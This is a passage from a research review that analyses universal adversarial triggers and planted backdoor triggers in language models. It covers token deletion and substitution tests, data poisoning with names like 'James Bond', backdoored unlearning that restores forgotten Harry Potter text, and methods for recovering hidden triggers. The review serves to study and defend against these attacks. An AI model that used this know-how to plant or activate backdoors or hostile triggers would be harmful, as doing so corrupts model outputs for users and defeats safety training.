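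The results suggest that the last word's category matters more than its identity. But the group names differ from most random words in grammar as well as meaning, because they are all plural nouns for people. Testing harmless plurals such as "plumbers" and "bricks" would help separate the two effects. Insults about plumbers would suggest that the trigger's other words create hostility towards any group that follows, while harmless text about them would make the model's existing associations with ethnic and national groups a more likely part of the explanation.

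The test also needs to use each new group name alone as a prompt. The original word alone led to explicit racism in only 2% of texts, but the figure could be higher for other groups.

### Keeping the surrounding words and changing the answer

The question-answering triggers allow a different kind of swap. Wallace and colleagues put a new target answer into each one, left the surrounding words alone, and measured how often the model returned the new answer. They had built two versions of each trigger, one using a single copy of the BiDAF model and one using two copies trained from different random starting points. They don't say which version they used for the swap:

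| Question type | Original answer, one-model trigger | Original answer, two-model trigger | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 31.6% | 44.5% |
| Who | 48.3% | 34.4% | 40.8% |
| When | 44.0% | 39.4% | 45.3% |
| Where | 46.7% | 42.9% | 49.2% |

The "why" trigger is the same in both versions, so its improvement is unambiguous. It succeeded on about 69 of 155 questions, up from 49. Depending on the version, the "when" and "where" triggers improved by one to six points, and the "who" trigger either fell by 7.5 points or rose by 6.4.

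The search had chosen the surrounding words for the original answers, but they worked about as well with answers it had never used. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the triggers' success depends relatively little on the target answer. The surrounding words seem to make any phrase look like an answer to a certain type of question.

Most swaps stayed within a category, replacing one person, month or city with another. Putting a city into the "when" trigger would test whether the category matters. The "why" swap was looser, replacing an infinitive that stated a purpose with a noun phrase, but it still worked. Wallace and colleagues don't report how often the new answers succeed without the surrounding words, though. The original "why" answer succeeded on only 0.6% of questions by itself. If the new one does much better alone, part of the improvement comes from the answer itself.

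### Can obvious words replace searched ones?

If a trigger works through its meaning, ordinary words with the same meaning should also work. Arockiaraj and colleagues provide a test of this with a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They placed different words in front of positive reviews and measured how many the classifier still got right:

| Words added | Accuracy on positive reviews |
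|---|---|
| None | 91.0% |
| "Bad", three times | 37.8% |
| Three frequent words from negative reviews | 38.1% |
| Best of a random sample of words | 11.3% |
| Three words from a gradient search | 8.6% |

Repeating "bad" lowered accuracy about two-thirds as much as the searched trigger did. The search also chose strongly negative words, such as "lifeless", so the remaining third could come from stronger meaning or from a quirk of the classifier. The comparison is also uneven, because Arockiaraj and colleagues picked the obvious words from at most two options, while the search tried a great many. Even the "random" words were the best of a sample. On negative reviews, the word "positive" repeated twice lowered accuracy from 89.3% to 47.2%, and a searched trigger of three words lowered it to 9.3%.

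A negative meaning is enough to produce much of the effect, but a trigger can work without it. Wallace and colleagues excluded a list of sentiment words from their search, and the resulting three-word trigger still reduced accuracy on positive reviews by about two-thirds. Their classifier may have been different, so this figure can't be reliably ranked against those in the table.

### One placeholder for every token

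Melamed and colleagues noticed that some tokens in their garbled prompts were obviously related to the original instruction, and guessed that these might produce the output while the rest had no effect. To test this, they replaced each of the first six tokens of every prompt, one at a time, with the "unknown" token, which stands for text a tokenizer can't encode. They measured the KL divergence between each prompt and its edited versions, and repeated the test on the natural prompts.

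Replacing tokens generally had a larger effect in garbled prompts than in natural ones. If the guess had been right, many of the replacements in garbled prompts would have changed nothing. In Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2, where the difference was especially clear, very few tokens in the garbled prompts could be replaced without changing the output distribution. Melamed and colleagues conclude that garbled prompts depend more than natural prompts do on all their tokens being present.

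Redundancy may explain part of the difference. A reader could guess most of the words in "Name two ways to aerate soil" from the others, and a language model probably can too. A string of fragments has fewer clues to a missing word.

The unknown token is also a strange replacement. Tokenizers that can break any text into small enough pieces rarely use it, so a model may have had little or no training on it. Hase and colleagues raised this problem with their example of a blank marker. Both kinds of prompt received the same token, so its strangeness alone doesn't explain why the garbled ones were affected more, but it may make the tokens in both look more important than they are.

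### Ten thousand replacements per position

Rakotonirina and colleagues tested many replacements for each token so that their results would not depend on any one of them. They started from the pruned autoprompts, which contained only tokens the model needed, and replaced each token in turn with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in Pythia's training data. This produced about 17 million edited prompts.

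At every position, most replacements reduced the BLEU score to below 0.2. But at every position except the last, a noticeable share left the continuation unchanged. Replacements that preserved the output became harder to find towards the end of the prompt, and almost no token could replace the last one without ruining the output.

For each token, Rakotonirina and colleagues collected all the replacements that left the continuation unchanged. This is the token's equivalent set. They found that 76.4% of tokens had at least one equivalent:

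| Type of token | Mean number of equivalents | Median | Share with more than 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 302.8 | 15 | About 39% |
| Language-like | 237.6 | 9 | 34% |
| Non-linguistic | 512.1 | 73.5 | 55% |

The 39% is a weighted average of the two figures below it. The mean is about 20 times the median because a minority of tokens have very large equivalent sets. Rakotonirina and colleagues call these filler tokens. Some token has to be in that position, since deleting it changes the output, but hundreds or thousands of different tokens work there. Key tokens have few equivalents, so they must carry more specific information.

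There is no natural boundary between the two. Rakotonirina and colleagues use 50 equivalents as the dividing line when they colour their examples. By that standard, about 39% of tokens are fillers, 37% have between 1 and 50 equivalents, and 24% have none. Last tokens make up about an eighth of all tokens in the pruned prompts, so even if none of them had an equivalent, they would account for only about half of the tokens without one.

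### What equivalent tokens have in common

If key tokens work through their meaning, their equivalents should be related words. Rakotonirina and colleagues checked this with FastText, which represents words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for related words. They measured how similar each language-like token was to its equivalents, and how similar the equivalents were to one another. Small sets of equivalents were more coherent on average. For example, "Irish" could replace "Ireland", and "Iran" could replace "Tehran". Other matches were looser, such as "subsequently" for "change", or "meeting", "leaving" and "remaining" for "forming".

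Chance wouldn't produce this pattern, because random words would have about the same average similarity in small and large sets. But FastText builds its representations partly from pieces of words, so "Irish" and "Ireland" would score as similar partly because of their spelling. A researcher repeating the test should also leave out tokens without equivalents, because a set that contains only the original token is perfectly coherent by definition.

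Large sets often contained unrelated tokens. The most common members were word fragments, numbers and parts of names. Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that some of these still convey something general. If the continuation needs a quantity or a date but not a particular one, 5, 10 and 18 are interchangeable, and so are surnames like Moore, Brown and Smith where any surname will do. Such a token means roughly "some number" or "some surname". A researcher could look for these cases by checking whether a token's equivalents come mostly from one category.

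Some replacements change the continuation only slightly. In one autoprompt, replacing "mushrooms" with "face" changed a phrase about the colour of the mushroom to one about the colour of the face and left the rest of the continuation unchanged. Rakotonirina and colleagues call this a trace of compositionality, meaning that the prompt's effect comes partly from the separate meanings of its parts.

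To measure how common this is, they took the cases where a replacement changed exactly one word of the continuation, about 3% of the total. The replacement token was more similar to the new word than to the old one in 59% of these cases, while the original token was more similar to the new word in only 48%. If meaning played no part, the two percentages should be about equal.

An 11-point difference is evidence of a tendency, but a weak one. The replacement token was still closer to the old word in 41% of cases, and the calculation leaves out the large majority of replacements, which changed nothing or changed more than one word. Some of the effect may also be copying, as with "face". Copying doesn't explain as easily why replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed "Arizona" to "Canada", because that change required information about where the two cities are.

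### Can people pick out the important tokens?

The tokens that Rakotonirina and colleagues had marked by hand as important had a median of 2 equivalents. For the other tokens, the text of the paper gives a median of 15, but a table in the appendix gives 35. The table is probably right, because the median for all tokens together is 15, and since the important tokens have a median of only 2, the median for the others should be above 15.

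The difference also holds within each type of token. Among language-like tokens, the median was 2 for those judged important and 23 for the others. Among non-linguistic tokens, it was 13.5 and 83 respectively. So the labellers did more than dismiss everything that looked like code or punctuation.

The labellers saw the continuation before labelling, which makes the task much easier. Anyone who knows that the output mentions the Greek Orthodox Church will mark "Greece" as important. The labels show that people can partly explain an autoprompt after seeing its output, but not that they could predict the output from the autoprompt alone. The labellers had also designed the study, so outside readers might do worse.

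### Why one placeholder and many replacements disagree

Melamed and colleagues found that nearly every token matters, while Rakotonirina and colleagues found that most tokens can be replaced. The two results are compatible, and the second study's data can produce both.

On average, 302.8 of 10,000 candidate replacements for a token left the output unchanged, so a replacement chosen at random works only about 3% of the time. If a placeholder behaves like a random token, replacing each token with it will make about 97% of them look essential. But when researchers try all 10,000 candidates, 76.4% of tokens have at least one replacement that works. A token may pass this test only because the candidates include the same word with a capital letter or a space in front, so the 76.4% doesn't mean that three-quarters of the tokens are unimportant.

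Replacing tokens with a single placeholder also can't distinguish key tokens from fillers. Suppose only three related words can replace one token, while 2,000 unrelated words can replace another. The placeholder will probably break the prompt in both cases.

The difference in outcome measures widens the gap. Rakotonirina and colleagues count a replacement as harmless if the model's most probable continuation stays the same, even though the probabilities behind it may have shifted a good deal. KL divergence changes with every such shift, so nearly all edits have some effect by that measure.

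Pruning the prompts first also affects the result, because unpruned prompts still contain tokens that do nothing, and almost any word can probably replace those. This may be one reason Cherepanova and Zou's random replacements broke over 70% of prompts rather than 97%.

Researchers can identify a filler token by testing 300 random replacements instead of all 10,000. In a sample that size, a token with 500 equivalents should produce about 15 successes, while a token with 15 equivalents will usually produce none. Researchers can then try related words for the tokens that had no successes, since random sampling is an inefficient way to find the few words that can replace a key token. For a universal trigger, they need a success-rate threshold for equivalence, as they do for pruning.

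### Readable triggers and the missing paraphrase tests

The graded series is much easier to apply when the trigger is an ordinary sentence. A researcher can paraphrase the whole trigger, change one fact in it, or replace it with a sentence on another subject. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) found three such triggers for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Each trigger can follow any maths problem without changing the correct answer.

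They found them by having GPT-4o add text to maths problems until DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model, got them wrong. This worked on 574 of 1,618 problems, and 114 of the altered problems also misled the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. When the researchers checked these by hand, only about 60% still had the same meaning as the original problem. From the successful cases, they picked three additions that did not depend on the problem, and tested them on 225 new ones. The table shows how many times more often the models made errors than they did without a trigger, assuming that the results follow the order in which the paper lists the triggers:

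| Trigger | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller model trained on R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about saving money | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| A fact about how much cats sleep | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| A question suggesting a wrong answer | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

Rajeev and colleagues write in their abstract that the sentence about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but in this table it has no effect on R1 and only a small effect on the smaller model. They also call the misleading question the most effective trigger on all models, which holds for R1 but not for the smaller model. The counts behind these ratios are small. Without a trigger, R1 got 1.5% of the 225 problems wrong, or three to four, so doubling the error rate adds only three or four wrong answers.

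The threefold increase for "any of the three" is even less certain, because the model has three chances to fail. If R1's error rate on a single attempt is 1.5% and its errors are independent, three attempts without any trigger would produce at least one error on 4.4% of problems, close to the reported 4.5% with triggers. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.3%, compared with a reported 8.0%. Errors probably cluster on the hardest problems, which would make the rates without triggers lower than these estimates, but the comparison needs three attempts without triggers as a control.

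The triggers also made answers longer. With a trigger, 28% of R1's responses and 26.4% of OpenAI o1's were more than one and a half times as long as the same model's response to the original problem. Response length varies between runs, and Rajeev and colleagues don't report how often a second run of the unchanged problem would be that much longer than the first.

It is hard to tell from these three triggers whether meaning matters. The misleading question is the most relevant to the task and did the most damage to R1, but both triggers that affected R1 contain a number and the sentence about cats doesn't, so the number could be responsible.

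Individual examples are more suggestive. R1 correctly answered 61 when asked for the length of a triangle's side. Given the same problem with a trigger question suggesting that the answer might be around 175, R1 failed to find a consistent solution, reasoned that the problem itself pointed to 175, and gave that as its answer, so it clearly used the trigger's content. Another published example is less convincing because the listed answer, apparently from DeepSeek V3, changed from 171.43 to 160 when the trigger was added, and 160 is correct. Replacing 175 with other numbers would show whether the wrong answers follow the suggestion.

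Two other studies vary how closely distracting material relates to the task. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) gave reasoning models questions along with unrelated documents, old chat history or misleading passages, and grouped these distractors by their similarity to the question. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer reasoning. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer outputs, so the extra reasoning seems to come from the models using similar material as if it were useful. But the misleading passages are probably the most similar to the question, so similarity may not be the only cause.

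*Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a less consistent pattern in models that process images as well as text, where distractors closer in meaning to the task did not always do more damage. In a perception task, distractors that conflicted with the target object did the most damage, while those that agreed with it did little or none. In a maths task, irrelevant distractors did the most damage, possibly because they were the least like the models' training data.

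None of these studies reports a paraphrase test of a fixed trigger. The March 2025 version of the paper by Rajeev and colleagues compares three different sentences, but not different wordings of the same one. A paraphrase test would need natural prompts as a control, because rewording an ordinary instruction can also change the output considerably. Melamed and colleagues gave GPT-4 the responses an instruction had produced and asked it to guess the instruction. In their five main examples, GPT-4's readable versions had KL divergences of 12.9 to 19.4 from the original, compared with 1.6 to 4.4 for the garbled twins. Across 100 instructions, garbled prompts that started from GPT-4's version ended up closer to the original than GPT-4's version was about 92% of the time. A trigger that loses some of its effect when reworded may therefore be no more sensitive to wording than any other prompt.

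A paraphrase test on reasoning models would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 1.5% to 3%, a researcher needs about 1,500 problems for each wording. The researcher could use fewer problems if they were harder, so that the model already made more mistakes, and the trigger still doubled the error rate.

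## Running the tests on triggers planted during training

Nobody knows in advance which features of a trigger found by search matter. With a backdoor trigger, the researcher knows which string the training data paired with the bad behaviour, but not which features of that string the model learned. A model that has only seen "James Bond" as a full name could respond to the whole name, to either word or to anything that looks similar, and all of these rules may fit its training data. Perturbation tests can help show which rule the model learned.

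### A two-word name

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, trained three small models on classification tasks in which "James Bond" came with a wrong label. They then inserted the name, or a variant of it, into texts from new tasks and counted how often the models gave the attacker's label. A pair of names that played no part in training provides the baseline:

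| Text inserted | Llama 3.2-3B | Qwen 2.5-3B | Gemma 2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 86.8% | 86.4% | 98.3% |
| "James" alone | 42.7% | 43.2% | 49.9% |
| "Bond" alone | 40.8% | 41.8% | 47.3% |
| Both words, one token between them | 74.3% | 78.2% | 90.6% |
| Both words, two tokens between them | 50.0% | 54.3% | 70.2% |
| Both words, three tokens between them | 45.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| Both words, 20 tokens between them | 43.7% | 47.0% | 50.1% |
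| Unrelated names | 19.9% | 18.8% | 20.1% |

In a two-word trigger, deleting one word is the same as testing the other alone, so one test shows both whether the deleted word is necessary and whether the remaining word is sufficient. After subtracting the baseline, each word alone produces 31% to 38% of the full trigger's effect. The two shares add up to 65% to 73%, so the rest of the effect depends on the combination. "James" scores slightly higher than "Bond" in every model, but the gap is under three points, and the full name's score varies by that much between two tables in the paper.

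Reversing the name to "Bond James" significantly reduced the success rate. If the models had simply added up the evidence from each word, the order would have made no difference. With 20 tokens between them, "James" and "Bond" worked hardly better than "James" alone, even though they were still in the right order. Sivapiromrat and colleagues write that success drops sharply after one inserted token, but in their results the larger drop comes with the second. Some of the inserted tokens were first names, such as "Henry" and "Mary", which may have made the text look like a different person's name.

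They also replaced "James" with "Jim", and "Bond" with "Bind". Success was lower but still notable, and they conclude that the models generalize to words with similar embeddings. However, "Jim Bond" contains "Bond", which succeeds 41% to 47% of the time by itself, so "Jim" contributes only if "Jim Bond" does better than that. "Bind" resembles "Bond" in spelling but not in meaning, so even a clear success would not show that meaning matters.

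The rest of the training data also affects how loosely a model learns a trigger. In further experiments, the models learned "James Bond" alongside other two-word names. When those names had embeddings close to that of "James Bond", "James" alone worked 71% to 80% of the time, compared with 43% to 53% when they were more distant. Putting 20 tokens between the two words now barely reduced the success rate, which stayed at 86% to 97%. In Llama, "Jim" and "John" alone also worked about 70% of the time, but both had been part of training triggers. Testing a first name that wasn't in any training trigger would show whether the model had learned something as general as "a man's first name".

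### Placement in backdoored unlearning

Unlearning is further training that is meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting to Forget*, studied backdoored versions of this process, in which the model appears to have forgotten the Harry Potter books but recalls them when the prompt contains a trigger. They trained a separate model for each combination of three trigger types and three placements, and tested each trigger where the model had learned it. The table gives the results of their basic training method, with higher scores meaning that the model remembers more:

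| Trigger | Placement | Questions about the books, no trigger | Questions about the books, with trigger | Word-for-word recall, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase stating the year | Front | 29.0 | 47.7 | 70.6 |
| Phrase stating the year | Middle | 30.5 | 31.6 | 2.5 |
| Phrase stating the year | End | 39.0 | 18.8 | 0.3 |
| Exclamation marks | Front | 27.0 | 44.2 | 57.2 |
| Exclamation marks | Middle | 39.0 | 42.9 | 1.1 |
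| Exclamation marks | End | 38.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| "Step-by-step" | Front | 32.2 | 43.0 | 79.5 |
| "Step-by-step" | Middle | 38.8 | 42.1 | 1.1 |
| "Step-by-step" | End | 39.5 | 6.2 | 0.2 |

The original model scored about 46 on the questions and 99.7 on recall. All three triggers restored much of the word-for-word recall when placed at the front of the prompt and almost none when placed elsewhere, so Shang and colleagues conclude that placement matters far more than surface form. Exclamation marks in the middle added only 4 points to the question score, compared with 17 at the front. They seem to work nearly as well in the middle because that model had forgotten little to begin with. At the end of the prompt, the triggers lowered the question scores by 20 to 38 points.

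Shang and colleagues also perturbed a finished trigger, the phrase stating the year, in a model trained with an improved method:

| Change to the trigger | Questions about the books | Word-for-word recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 90.7 |
| Moved back by three tokens | 42.1 | 1.4 |
| Moved back by seven tokens | 27.6 | 1.0 |
| One word replaced | 50.9 | 89.2 |
| One word abbreviated | 52.6 | 89.3 |

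The trigger still works after a small change in wording, but not after a small change in position. Both rewordings kept most of the original text, including the year, so they don't show that the model responds to the phrase's meaning. A paraphrase that shares no words with the original would test this better.

Their explanation is that language models attend disproportionately to the first few tokens of a prompt. When they blocked attention to the first eight positions, recall fell from 90.7 to 0.1. But the trigger is in those positions, so this also blocked attention to most or all of the trigger. The result would be much the same even if the position had no special role.

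Ordinary backdoors did not show the same sensitivity. When Shang and colleagues planted them in Llama 2 7B Chat without unlearning, triggers for wrong sentiment labels, slanted sentiment and refusals succeeded 98% to 100% of the time at every position. A jailbreak trigger succeeded 31% to 36% of the time, but the model complied with 24% to 26% of the requests even without it. These triggers were also tested only in the positions where the model had learned them. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a trigger in any of these positions, but it doesn't test whether the trigger still works after being moved.

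Some ordinary backdoor triggers depend on their position in the request. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) put three planted jailbreak triggers at the front, middle and end of 50 harmful requests. In Llama 2, one trigger succeeded about equally often in every position (64% to 66%), but another fell from 66% at the front to 18% at the end. They conclude that position has minimal effect, but this drop from 33 successes to 9 is far too large to be chance.

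### Near misses

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction the model has learned, to act in a certain way if a certain phrase appears in the input. Microsoft found that partial, corrupted or approximate versions of the phrase can activate the behaviour at high rates, although in theory only the exact phrase should, and calls such backdoors "fuzzy".

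Li, Han and colleagues tested ten fragments of each of their triggers. The fragments worked 6% to 70% of the time, compared with 38% to 70% for the full triggers. They conclude that a trigger's exact form hardly matters, but some of their results contradict this. One trigger was a made-up eight-letter word. In Qwen 2.5, its first four letters worked about as well as the whole word (48% against 50%), while its last four worked only 12% of the time. In Llama 2, the last four letters did better than the first four (52% against 32%), though with 50 requests the difference could be chance. Cutting a made-up word also changes how the tokenizer splits what is left, so a fragment may share few tokens with the original.

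These tests also need a control without a trigger. The Llama 2 model that Shang and colleagues tested complied with about a quarter of harmful requests when no trigger was present, so a fragment with a 30% success rate may have almost no effect. In Qwen, the last three letters of the made-up word succeeded only 6% of the time. This suggests a low baseline for that backdoor and makes the 48% success rate of the first four letters more convincing.

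A fuzzy trigger may still activate only rarely in everyday use. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), one-word triggers activated a backdoor on about 1% of ordinary queries, and five-word triggers on 0.1%. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* reports that most models showed no sign of the planted behaviour when a single-token trigger was absent. But ordinary queries seldom contain text that closely resembles the trigger, so a low rate of accidental activation doesn't show that a model has learned the exact string. Attackers can also make a trigger stricter. *Lethe* (2025) describes an attack that scatters several trigger words across a prompt and activates only when all of them are present.

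Even when the training data contain only one exact trigger string, a model can learn to respond to variants of it, including some that don't share its meaning. So if a trigger found by search still works after a word is replaced, meaning may not be the reason. The new word may have similar letters or a nearby embedding, or the remaining words may be enough without it. To show that meaning matters, a researcher should compare replacements that mean the same but look different with replacements that look similar but mean something else. If meaning matters in a trigger containing "doctors", replacing that word with "physicians" should preserve the effect, and replacing it with "doctored" should not.

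Some planted triggers do seem to extend to text with a related meaning. In *Rapid Poison* (2026), poisoned examples about ChatGPT made a safety filter wrongly flag 98% of harmless queries about ChatGPT and 70% of those about Claude. The two names look nothing alike, so the filter may have learned to react to the broader topic of AI assistants.

But the trigger's meaning doesn't have to fit the behaviour it causes. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) planted triggers for smoking-related output in a model that generates both text and images. "Tobacco" succeeded 66.8% of the time and "pillow" 66.2%. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model in which a nine-token Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. Classifiers trained to detect the language still labelled the triggered text as English through the model's middle and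 late layers, so the phrase doesn't seem to work by making the model represent the text as French early on.

### Recovering an unknown trigger

Deletion can also help find a trigger that nobody has disclosed. An early example is ONION, a defence that Fanchao Qi and colleagues published in 2021. It deletes each word of an input in turn and uses GPT-2 to measure perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. If *p₀* is the perplexity of the full text and *pᵢ* the perplexity without word *i*, the word's suspicion score is

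$$f_i=p_0-p_i$$

A high score means the text reads more naturally without the word. This can expose a nonsense word, but "James Bond" would hardly stand out in a film review. The score also doesn't measure whether the word affects the suspect model's output.

Running the shortened inputs through the suspect model is more direct, if the researcher has an input that causes the bad behaviour. Partial matches complicate this test too. In the Llama model trained on "James Bond", the full name succeeded on 87% of inputs and "James" alone on 43%. Deleting "Bond" could therefore leave the wrong label in place on up to half of the inputs where the full name worked. The test needs many inputs, because a researcher with only one could easily conclude that "Bond" was irrelevant.

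Often there is no such input to start from. Backdoored models tend to memorize their poisoned examples, so *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) gets the models to reproduce them, often with the trigger included. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the resulting scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and reconstructed working triggers for most of the models backdoored to write vulnerable code.

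*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorization idea on another backdoor and had less success. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The backdoor's trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise, whereas the scanner looks for fixed strings. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tried to reconstruct triggers defined by their meaning, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

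Near misses also make it harder to say what counts as a successful recovery. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) ranks candidate trigger tokens by comparing a suspect model's weights with those of the model it came from, without running the suspect. The top-ranked candidate was a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, though an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar calls the result a "trigger-equivalent token" because close variants of a trigger probably work too. If they do, the model's behaviour may not identify one exact string.

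Li, Han and colleagues use a search similar to GCG and keep any string whose success rate passes a threshold. But such searches also find triggers in models without backdoors, so a working string may be unrelated to the planted trigger. If a researcher has the original model and the string works on that too, it is probably an ordinary adversarial trigger.

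## From test results to an explanation of the vulnerability

A perturbation test can show that a trigger stops working without its last word, but not why the model responds to such a string in the first place. Researchers have put forward at least five explanations. They rarely spell out what these imply for edited triggers, so the predictions below are the ones that follow most naturally from each core claim:

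| Explanation | Core claim | Deletion | Shuffling | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset artefacts | Certain words went with certain labels in the training data | One or two associated words produce most of the effect | Little damage | Any word with the same association works, whatever it means |
| Task shortcuts | The model follows a simple rule instead of doing the task | Only words that feed the rule matter | Damage if the rule depends on position | Anything of the right type works, and anything of the wrong type fails |
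| Semantic region | The model represents the trigger much like the texts it leads to | The effect fades as the trigger loses meaning | Little damage if the words' meanings simply add up | Related words work, and unrelated ones fail |
| Ordinary language processing | The model treats the trigger like any other text and relies on the last token and a few key tokens | The last token and the key tokens matter most | Moving the last token does the most damage | Related words can replace key tokens, and almost anything can replace fillers |
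| Internal capture | The trigger dominates the information that reaches the output | Tokens that carry most of this influence matter | Damage if the influence depends on position | Any token with a similar influence works, whatever it means |

### Words tied to a label in the training data

If a word nearly always appeared with one label during training, a model can learn to give that label whenever it sees the word. A trigger would then be a word or two with an unusually strong association. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures this by comparing how often a word *w* and a label *c* occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

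$$\text{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Suppose a word appears in 1% of sentences and a third of sentences have the label "contradiction". By chance, the two would occur together in 0.33% of sentences. If they occur together in 0.9%, the PMI is log 2.7, or about 1.

Wallace and colleagues calculated PMI for every word in SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs used to train their inference models. They looked up ten trigger words for each label an attacker might target. All ten words for "contradiction" ranked above the 97th percentile, and "nobody" came first in the whole vocabulary. For "neither", eight of the ten ranked above the 98th percentile.

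They also ran the analysis in reverse, which is a stronger test because it involves no search. They took three of the words most associated with contradiction, including "no" and "tv", and put each in front of sentences that followed logically from the ones before them. One model's accuracy on these sentences fell from 89.5% to between 1.5% and 3.8%. The word "tv" has nothing to do with contradiction in ordinary English, so the data explain its effect much better than its meaning does.

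The explanation works less well for the third label, "follows". Four of its ten trigger words ranked above the 99.7th percentile for association with the label, but attacks that tried to produce it mostly failed. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict this label when the two sentences share many words. A universal trigger can't create that overlap, because it has to be the same for every pair of sentences.

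For reading comprehension, the evidence is weaker still. Wallace and colleagues calculated how strongly each word within four tokens of an answer was associated with the question type. Of the 30 tokens around the answers in their four triggers, 18 ranked in the top tenth, but seven ranked at or near the bottom. Four of those seven are in the "why" trigger, which has only six tokens around its answer.

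They then built new triggers from the ten most associated words for each position, made 20 random versions per question type, and reported the one that did best on average across five models:

| Question type | Target answer alone | Best version built from associated words | Searched trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 34.4% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 39.4% |
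| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 42.9% |

Wallace and colleagues conclude that simple word associations can't fully account for these triggers. The results for three of the question types fit that conclusion, but for "who" questions, associated words produced over half of what the searched words added. The "why" result is also ambiguous, because the random versions put associated words in a random order, and shuffling alone had nearly disabled the original "why" trigger. The test therefore doesn't show whether the associations were too weak or the words were in the wrong places.

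The same weakness appears in systems newer than the SNLI models. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, report that models built to filter harmful requests often rely on keywords that happened to appear with certain labels in training. The models' performance drops sharply when the distribution of those keywords changes.

### Shortcuts for the task

A model can also learn a rule that usually gives the right answer without doing the task. For a "who" question, it might pick a person's name in a likely position and ignore most of the question. Unlike an artefact, this rule isn't tied to particular words, so it can explain why the question-answering triggers kept working when Wallace and colleagues substituted a different name, month or city.

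Their best evidence is that the triggers nearly always succeeded on questions cut down to the question word. The idea for this test came from work by Sugawara and colleagues, who found that models often give the same answer to "when?" as to the full question. If a model answers by finding something of the right type, a trigger that contains a date surrounded by words typical of dates should succeed nearly every time.

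But a one-word question has no single correct answer. Any person in the paragraph is a reasonable response to "who?", so choosing the trigger's name isn't a mistake. The result is still informative because the model chose that name every time, even when the paragraph contained others. To show that the surrounding words were responsible, the researchers would have to run the same one-word questions with only the target answer added, which they don't report doing. With full questions, the triggers succeeded less than half of the time, so the model usually does more than match types.

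Results from other models also support the idea that the models share a shortcut. Wallace and colleagues tested the triggers on three other models, which had different designs but were trained on the same questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question type, the full trigger succeeded more often than the target answer alone. On a model that reads words character by character, the "why" trigger succeeded on 20.6% of questions and the answer alone on none. All four models could easily have learned the same rule because it suits the training data, while a quirk of BiDAF's internal workings would be unlikely to carry over so consistently.

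### A place among similar texts

Subhash and colleagues propose that a trigger acts like a point in the model's representation space. Texts with similar meanings have similar internal representations, so they form regions in this space. On this view, the search finds a string that lands in the region of the texts it is supposed to produce, and the model continues as if it had read one of them. This would explain how a string that people find nonsensical can affect a model in the same way as meaningful text.

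To test the idea, they compared ten groups of short texts in the smallest version of GPT-2:

1. They collected four versions of the GPT-2 trigger, the racist texts used to build it, other racist texts, and seven groups of sentences that ChatGPT had written on various subjects.
2. They ran each text through the model and averaged the final-layer representations of its tokens, which gave one list of 768 numbers per text.
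3. They used UMAP, a method that compresses such lists while trying to keep similar items close together, to reduce each list to between 3 and 250 numbers.
4. They measured the distances between the trigger versions and each group.

The triggers were closest to the two groups of racist text across a range of UMAP settings and four distance measures.

Subhash and colleagues warn that dimensionality reduction may give an incomplete picture. UMAP can distort distances, and they chose it over two other methods they tried because it gave the most useful results. ChatGPT wrote every group of sentences outside the racist region, so the clusters may partly separate rough writing from polished writing. Averaging is also a weakness because it gives each token equal weight, although GPT-2 predicts the next word from the last position. The final layer is where the model prepares that prediction, so the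 trigger may resemble racist text there only because the model is about to write some, which would not explain why the trigger works.

Two further triggers, about vaccines and a flat Earth, suggest that the region is less specific. Both were close to the texts used to build them, but also to texts that argued the opposite, and the model sometimes wrote in favour of vaccines or against a flat Earth. The region seems to capture a trigger's topic better than the opinion the trigger is meant to produce. This is still informative because it matches what the model wrote.

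The geometric analysis and the perturbation tests may have used different models. The geometric analysis used GPT-2, but Subhash and colleagues probably ran the tests on OPT-350M, the model from the attention analysis just before them.

The paper's edited triggers would allow a much better test. If position in the space explains the effect, the 6 word orders that worked should lie closer to the racist texts than the 18 that failed, even though all 24 contain the same words. The same comparison would work for the 100 random last words.

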